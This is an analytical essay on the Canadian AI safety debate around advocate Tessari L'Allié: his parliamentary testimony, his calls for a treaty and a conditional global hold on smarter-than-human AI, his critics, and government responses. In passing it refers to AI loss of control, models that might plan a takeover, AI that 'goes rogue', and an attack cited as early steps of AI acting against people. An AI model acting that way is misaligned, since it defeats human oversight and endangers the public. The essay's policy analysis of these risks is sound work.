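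Stan (2026) reports in *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety* that the June national AI strategy included money but no concrete timelines for safety regulation. In September, Carney proposed an international "technology stability board". But when a reporter asked a week before the quarter ended whether Canada was leading that effort, the AI minister talked about domestic legislation and research funding, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026). The plan was at best partly done when the deadline passed.

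### Less law at home

In January 2024 Tessari L'Allié told MPs that legislation was essential. He wanted AIDA to ban or regulate high-risk uses and capabilities, create a culture of safety that could grow with the technology, and let the government respond quickly as AI changed. At the same hearing, Todd Bailey of Scale AI, an organisation that supports Canadian AI projects, objected that "we can't regulate the unknown" and warned that vague rules would drive companies abroad, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, wanted Parliament to pass the bill as soon as possible and extend it to catastrophic risks.

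AIDA died a year later. In February 2025, Tessari L'Allié was still urging the government to act when Nichol (2025) interviewed him for *Vita* magazine as spokesperson for the Coalition for Responsible AI, a citizens' group. In January 2026, he told the ethics committee that his white paper didn't "openly call for much new regulation", because a good rule for today's AI might be out of date within a month.

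He compared AI to a bear cub. If legislators take five years to write a law against the cub's scratches and bites, they will by then be facing a full-grown grizzly and will need quite different protection. So he advised them to pass a few simple rules quickly, such as a ban on deepfakes, and otherwise to enforce existing law and give regulators more money and power.

The comparison can also support the opposite conclusion, that anyone who knows the cub will become a grizzly should start building the enclosure now. The fast-moving regulator he wanted, working under a very general law, would be like that enclosure, though he couldn't promise that it would work. The white paper's ban on unacceptable capabilities would presumably need new law as well.

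So his position has changed less than "not much new regulation" suggests. He has conceded to Bailey that detailed rules for unknown technology go wrong, but Bailey wanted to take more time, while Tessari L'Allié wants to give a regulator more freedom. He hasn't turned against legislation either. In June 2026 he called a federal chatbot bill a good first step whose effect would depend heavily on the details, according to The Canadian Press' *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026).

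### And a halt abroad

His position on pausing has moved further. In 2023, he told Brownell that he shared the concerns of people asking for a pause, though AIGS Canada wasn't yet asking for one. Two years later, the white paper treated a global pause as an open question that needed urgent research and should be discussed in international talks.

Thériault, an MP, first asked Tessari L'Allié whether building defences against ever more powerful systems was a losing strategy, and whether the world would eventually have to stop developing them. "Absolutely," Tessari L'Allié said. In a later round, Thériault cited a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that people understand perhaps 3% of how these systems work inside, and asked why not concentrate on negotiating a global ban. Tessari L'Allié brought up the police in downtown Montreal in his reply, and said the government must protect the public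 by putting development of such systems on hold, at least until people know how to set them up safely. Thériault asked whether a global agreement could quickly become a global ban. Tessari L'Allié said yes, and that it could at least provide "a break", in the official translation.

His opening statement asked only for talks and a treaty. He called for a "hold" only in reply to a sympathetic questioner, and he attached two conditions: every country has to take part, and the hold ends when someone shows how to build the systems safely. Miotti went further that afternoon and asked Canada to prohibit superintelligence on its own soil without waiting for other countries. Tessari L'Allié didn't say who would decide that a system was safe, or by what test. Governments could therefore be agreeing to very different treaties, since the hold could last a year or forever.

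### Would Washington and Beijing sign?

MP Gurbux Saini objected that the United States, China and Russia don't care about the danger as long as they come out on top. Tessari L'Allié replied that these countries are vulnerable too, and "that's where our opening is". He thought the Trump administration was unlikely to lead any talks, but expected the United States to need a treaty eventually.

Both sides could cite events from the autumn of 2026. In September, after a bad summer for AI safety, Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax. In the invented numbers above, that puts *p* at about zero, and a president who believes that has no reason to give up the race. But on 29 September he and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026).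 Six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The accord shows that even a hostile administration can move within months, which gives some support to Tessari L'Allié's hope that events will change minds. Outside auditors might also help if anyone ever has to verify a treaty. But the accord binds no government, excludes China and pauses nothing. It also doesn't show that Washington would accept limits its rivals could inspect, which is the hard part of his plan.

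An executive order that Trump signed the same day may even make a treaty harder to write, because it defines "super intelligence" as all artificial intelligence. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, objects that the term can then no longer mark the point at which more capable systems need closer checks. A treaty to hold back smarter-than-human AI needs to specify such a point.

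In November Canada joined five other countries and ten AI companies in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Under it, companies agree to some independent testing and to shut systems down when they go wrong. The call is open to new signatories, so it somewhat resembles the text that Tessari L'Allié wants ready for the great powers. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reports that neither the United States nor China has signed, and that it is unclear how anyone would enforce it.

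## How Canadians have received the case

Few commentators have responded to Tessari L'Allié by name, and most who have are MPs or fellow witnesses at committee hearings. The wider Canadian debate has been about Hinton, Bengio and the movement that warns of catastrophe from AI. Many of the criticisms made in that debate also apply to him, and a few fit his proposals better than they fit their intended targets.

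### "Doom, Inc."

Brownell's article of November 2023 is the main exception, though even it treats Tessari L'Allié as a local example of a wider campaign. She alleges that the year's open letters and headlines about extinction came out of a "coordinated and well-funded" global effort to persuade lawmakers and the public. Her evidence is mostly about funding. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker funded largely by a Facebook co-founder and his wife, had given money to the two organisations behind the best-known letters, though one said it had received none since 2020. Open Philanthropy was also paying the salaries of technology fellows in the US Senate and had made at least six grants to researchers at Canadian institutions.

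Tessari L'Allié's part in this looks small. Brownell watched him speak at a rally of about 20 people on Parliament Hill, in the rain and over the noise of a bigger demonstration. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gets money from Open Philanthropy, gave him US$87,000 in one grant and US$17,000 in another. Brownell writes that the grants helped launch his organisation, AIGS Canada. He answered that they were for individuals, not for the organisation.

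Both accounts can be true. AIGS Canada did not incorporate until 2023, so a fund that wanted to support the work in 2022 more or less had to pay a person. His distinction is accurate as accounting, but giving the founder of a tiny non-profit US$104,000 obviously helps the non-profit. A better defence is that his conversion began in 2015, seven years before the grants. The money can't explain why he believed in the cause, though it probably affected how much time he could spend on it.

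### The rebuttal, point by point

His organisation, AI Governance & Safety Canada (AIGS), replied the next day with *AIGS's rebuttal to The Logic's article "Doom Inc."*. AIGS thought that it and its founder had come out "relatively unscathed", and used the rebuttal's five points to defend the wider movement.

1. *Brownell left out the risks that worry people.* This is mostly fair. She mentions a few scenarios, such as an AI that takes an order to make paperclips too literally, but doesn't examine them. She also quotes nothing from Tessari L'Allié on weaponisation or control, which AIGS Canada says he raised repeatedly in the interview. Still, a reporter can trace money accurately without deciding whether the cause is right.
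2. *Funding to make AI more capable is 100 times greater than funding to make it safe.* AIGS Canada gives no source for the ratio, and it is a weak reply anyway, because money on one side doesn't make money on the other uninteresting. If capability spending runs to "hundreds of billions", a hundredth of it is at least two billion dollars, which is plenty for a journalist to ask about.
3. *Effective altruism is not why people worry about AI.* This is at least partly right. Bengio told Brownell he wasn't an effective altruist. But AIGS Canada also says the concern would be growing even if the movement had never existed, and nobody can test that.
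4. *Brownell missed a growing consensus.* AIGS Canada cites hundreds of expert signatories, a statement by 28 countries, and a figure of 83% of Americans who believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. Brownell in fact opens with the experts' statement and quotes it in full. Signatures also count only the people who signed, and public opinion is poor evidence about how machines will behave.
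5. *Caring about AI safety doesn't make someone a "doomer".* True, since people who had given up wouldn't write policy briefs, but this has no bearing on whether the danger is real. AIGS Canada added that its mission wasn't to make people fear AI. In January 2026 Tessari L'Allié told MPs that if they found the situation "downright scary", they were not alone.

Neither a billionaire's funding nor the agreement of hundreds of experts changes whether an argument is sound, but funding affects how much that agreement counts as evidence. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told Brownell that abundant money was probably influencing which junior researchers entered the field and what they studied. If so, a long list of worried researchers is weaker evidence than it seems. Hinton and Bengio's views are harder to discount on these grounds because they made their names by making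 AI more capable.

The rebuttal would also have been more convincing if it had mentioned the two grants, because it defends Open Philanthropy and the founder had received money from a fund Open Philanthropy supports.

### Sutton, Hajian and Janssen

Richard Sutton, often named with Hinton and Bengio as a Canadian pioneer of AI, refused to sign the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. He had read Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the physicist Max Tegmark, and told Brownell that he had looked for an argument and found only people "using all the levers to generate fear". He was not talking about Tessari L'Allié, whose case does have premises that a critic can reject one by one. Sutton's other complaint, that the disaster scenarios are implausible, is more serious because in 2023 there was little public evidence that AI would act against people unprompted. The best reply is that, since the Hugging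 Face attack, the early steps of such a scenario are hard to call implausible, though the later ones are still hypothetical.

Amir Hajian, a vice-president at the Toronto company Arteria AI, worried that fear of AI would help big technology companies build "a moat". Those companies can afford to follow expensive safety rules that smaller rivals can't. Lawmakers could address his concern by applying the rules only to the largest models, as Hadfield suggested for a mandatory registry at a hearing in January 2024. Bailey warned at the same hearing that companies would then keep their models just under the size threshold, and that smaller models can do some of the same harm.

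Hajian's objection applies more to Tessari L'Allié than to many others who warn about AI, because he wanted the law to cover research and open-source models, which small developers also work on. He did want strong oversight to keep lobbyists from capturing the regulator. That would protect small companies from a rigged system, but they would still bear the cost of complying with fair rules.

Nicole Janssen, who co-runs the Edmonton company AltaML, was relieved that Canadian policymakers weren't fixating on doomsday. She called AI the biggest opportunity the country would have in a lifetime. But AltaML builds custom software for businesses and governments, which doesn't require AI that outperforms people at everything, so Canada could pursue the opportunity she described and still back a treaty against smarter-than-human AI. That reply became harder for Tessari L'Allié to make in March 2026,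 when he asked for an immediate moratorium on the latest AI agents, which can do ordinary work such as building software or running a sales campaign.

### Two experts' timelines

Janssen and Tessari L'Allié were both witnesses on 29 January 2024, but they never debated. Janssen spoke a few sentences in support of Bill C-27, which he also supported, before her connection failed, and she never resumed her testimony (House of Commons, 2024).

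Bailey came closest to opposing him. He told MPs that AI was "still just math" and that fear was "not a worthy legislator", but he spoke first, so he can't have been answering Tessari L'Allié's testimony. Hadfield, who spoke next, said the potentially catastrophic risk from large models was not "just fear talking", though her examples were financial instability, election interference and threats to national security, not loss of control.

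Conservative MP Rick Perkins then contrasted the two men's positions, asking how MPs should weigh "just advanced math" against the claim that AI could end humanity within two to five years, according to openparliament.ca. Tessari L'Allié had actually said that human-level AI might arrive in that time, but he did not correct Perkins. Bailey said the experts he talked to put world-ending risk perhaps 20 or 30 years away, so there was time to regulate. Tessari L'Allié replied that their positions didn't necessarily conflict. He said that computing power, data and investment were all growing exponentially, and that AI could reach human level as suddenly as COVID had arrived.

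He was too polite. Parliament could safely wait for a better bill if Bailey was right, but not if Tessari L'Allié was. Both relayed the views of experts they didn't name, so the MPs had little basis for choosing between them. The committee spent about the last twenty minutes of the meeting on a motion about cellphone prices.

### What MPs wanted to ask

Eight MPs questioned Tessari L'Allié over ten rounds at the ethics committee in January 2026. The table groups the rounds by subject, based on the House of Commons of Canada transcript.

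| Round | MP | Subjects the MP raised | Smarter-than-human AI or catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Barrett | Evidence for intervention, chatbots and suicide, sexual images of children, deepfakes, youth jobs | At the start and end |
| 2 | Sari | Dependence on AI, digital sovereignty, education | No |
| 3 | Thériault | Defence against powerful AI, misuse, superpower rivalry | Throughout |
| 4 | Cooper | Chatbots and teenagers, labelling | No |
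| 5 | Church | Children, labelling, deepfakes, capabilities to ban | Indirectly |
| 6 | Thériault | A global ban, time left | Throughout |
| 7 | Hardy | Jobs, water, electricity | In passing |
| 8 | Saini | Regulation and innovation, AI in government, weapons | In the last question |
| 9 | Hardy | Polarisation, deepfakes, public media, early legislation | No |
| 10 | Lapointe | Flexible law, international coordination, Canada's approach | Indirectly |

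In five of the ten rounds, MPs brought up other topics: children and deepfakes in three rounds each, chatbots and jobs in two each, and water in one. Only Thériault stayed on smarter-than-human AI for a whole round, and he did so twice.

Tessari L'Allié partly invited this focus on present harms. He had opened with chatbots that talked teenagers into suicide, and Cooper began by saying he wanted to "drill down" on that. Examples of present harm get MPs' attention, but MPs then want to discuss those harms.

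Hardy said that people often picture AI "a bit like in the film The Terminator", and that even some decision-makers think such an outcome unlikely. He then raised what he called a practical matter, workers losing their jobs and needing food banks. Later he said that writing one email with AI used about half a litre of water. Tessari L'Allié replied that companies don't disclose the real numbers, and that by some figures the impact was about the same as a golf course's. His answer suggests he doesn't adopt every complaint about AI.

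None of the eight disputed that smarter-than-human AI could be dangerous. In the second hour, Barrett returned to his view that present harms might have to come first. He told other witnesses that superintelligence posed "an existential crisis for our species, but first" he wanted to talk about chatbots and sexual deepfakes. More evidence of danger won't persuade someone who already accepts the danger but wants to address present harms first. A better reply is that the two problems need largely different people, since justice officials can work on a deepfake law while diplomats draft a treaty.

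In March the industry committee engaged more with his own argument. According to the House of Commons transcript, Conservative MP Raquel Dancho cited his white paper's definition of AGI and asked about its proposal for a task force under the prime minister. The Bloc's Gabriel Ste-Marie went through his 2024 recommendations and asked what had come of them, to which Tessari L'Allié replied, "Baby steps." Liberal MP Parm Bains used his whole round to ask a university vice-president about supercomputers, commercial research and Canadian AI companies.

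No MP asked about the moratorium, Tessari L'Allié's most drastic request that day. Duvenaud had backed him on loss of control but was less worried about the models of the time. He thought their safety mechanisms were adequate, though models capable of planning a takeover might be only six to eighteen months away.

### The politicians who want a prohibition

Some parliamentarians have since asked for more than Tessari L'Allié did in January. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls on Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligent AI. By early June 2026 it named nine MPs and four senators as supporters:

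- Liberal MPs Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault
- Conservative MPs William Stevenson, Joël Godin, Cathay Wagantall and Arnold Viersen
- Martin Champoux, on behalf of the Bloc Québécois's MPs
- Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay, whom ControlAI lists as an independent MP
- Senators Colin Deacon, Tony Loffreda, Kim Pate and Mary Jane McCallum

The supporters' spread across parties is more impressive than their number. Of the eight MPs who questioned Tessari L'Allié in January, the list covers only Thériault, through the Bloc's collective endorsement. ControlAI ran the campaign, and there is no evidence that Tessari L'Allié recruited any of these supporters. ControlAI's statement is stricter than the hold he described to Thériault, because it includes no condition for lifting the prohibition.

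### The government's answer

The Canadian Press reported that warnings of extinction had largely faded from the headlines after Trump returned to office, as Canada and other countries shifted their focus to AI's economic benefits. The warnings returned to the headlines in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

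Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, responded that such warnings were not new and that regulatory and technical solutions existed, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026). He pointed to measures in privacy legislation, which would do little to control an AI system that nobody can switch off. Asked at a Montreal conference a week later whether AI posed an existential risk, he avoided a direct answer and said, "We take all the risks seriously." His predecessor, François-Philippe Champagne, was more direct in 2023, when he told The Logic that at that year's British AI summit "everyone acknowledged" the potential existential risk.

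Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, was on the same Montreal panel. He objected to people putting the chance of extinction at a figure such as 10%, and called such numbers a "gut vibe check". He is right that they aren't measurements, but a government deciding how much to prepare still has to judge the odds, whether or not it states a number. Nichols reported for BetaKit that in November Cohere joined the Paris Call, which Canada also signed.

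Solomon was more specific by then. Jäger (2026), in *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*, quotes him calling the alignment problem, in which AI "goes rogue", "a real concern". This is close to what Tessari L'Allié calls the control problem. Much of Solomon's domestic answer concerned other issues, such as deepfakes, the right to have data deleted and surveillance pricing. His order of priorities resembled Barrett's. McLauchlan (2026), in *Canada's AI strategy promises to protect citizens*, reports that when the national strategy came out in June, Carney had promised legislation within weeks to protect children, while critics complained that the strategy was too weak.

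Other measures do bear on loss of control. Solomon cited another $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which works on model testing and incident reporting, and a partnership with Britain to track alignment problems. Canada and Germany are also funding LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to design AI that cannot go rogue. The Canadian Press puts their investment at up to $300 million, while Jäger puts it at $150 million. The figures would match if each country were paying half, though neither report says so.

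Solomon didn't mention Tessari L'Allié in these remarks, and there is no evidence that Tessari L'Allié caused any of the measures. They also differ on whether development should pause. "To solve the alignment problem, you've got to build better AI," Solomon said. The hold that Tessari L'Allié wants could end if LawZero's research succeeds. Solomon is funding that research but isn't asking anyone to stop in the meantime.
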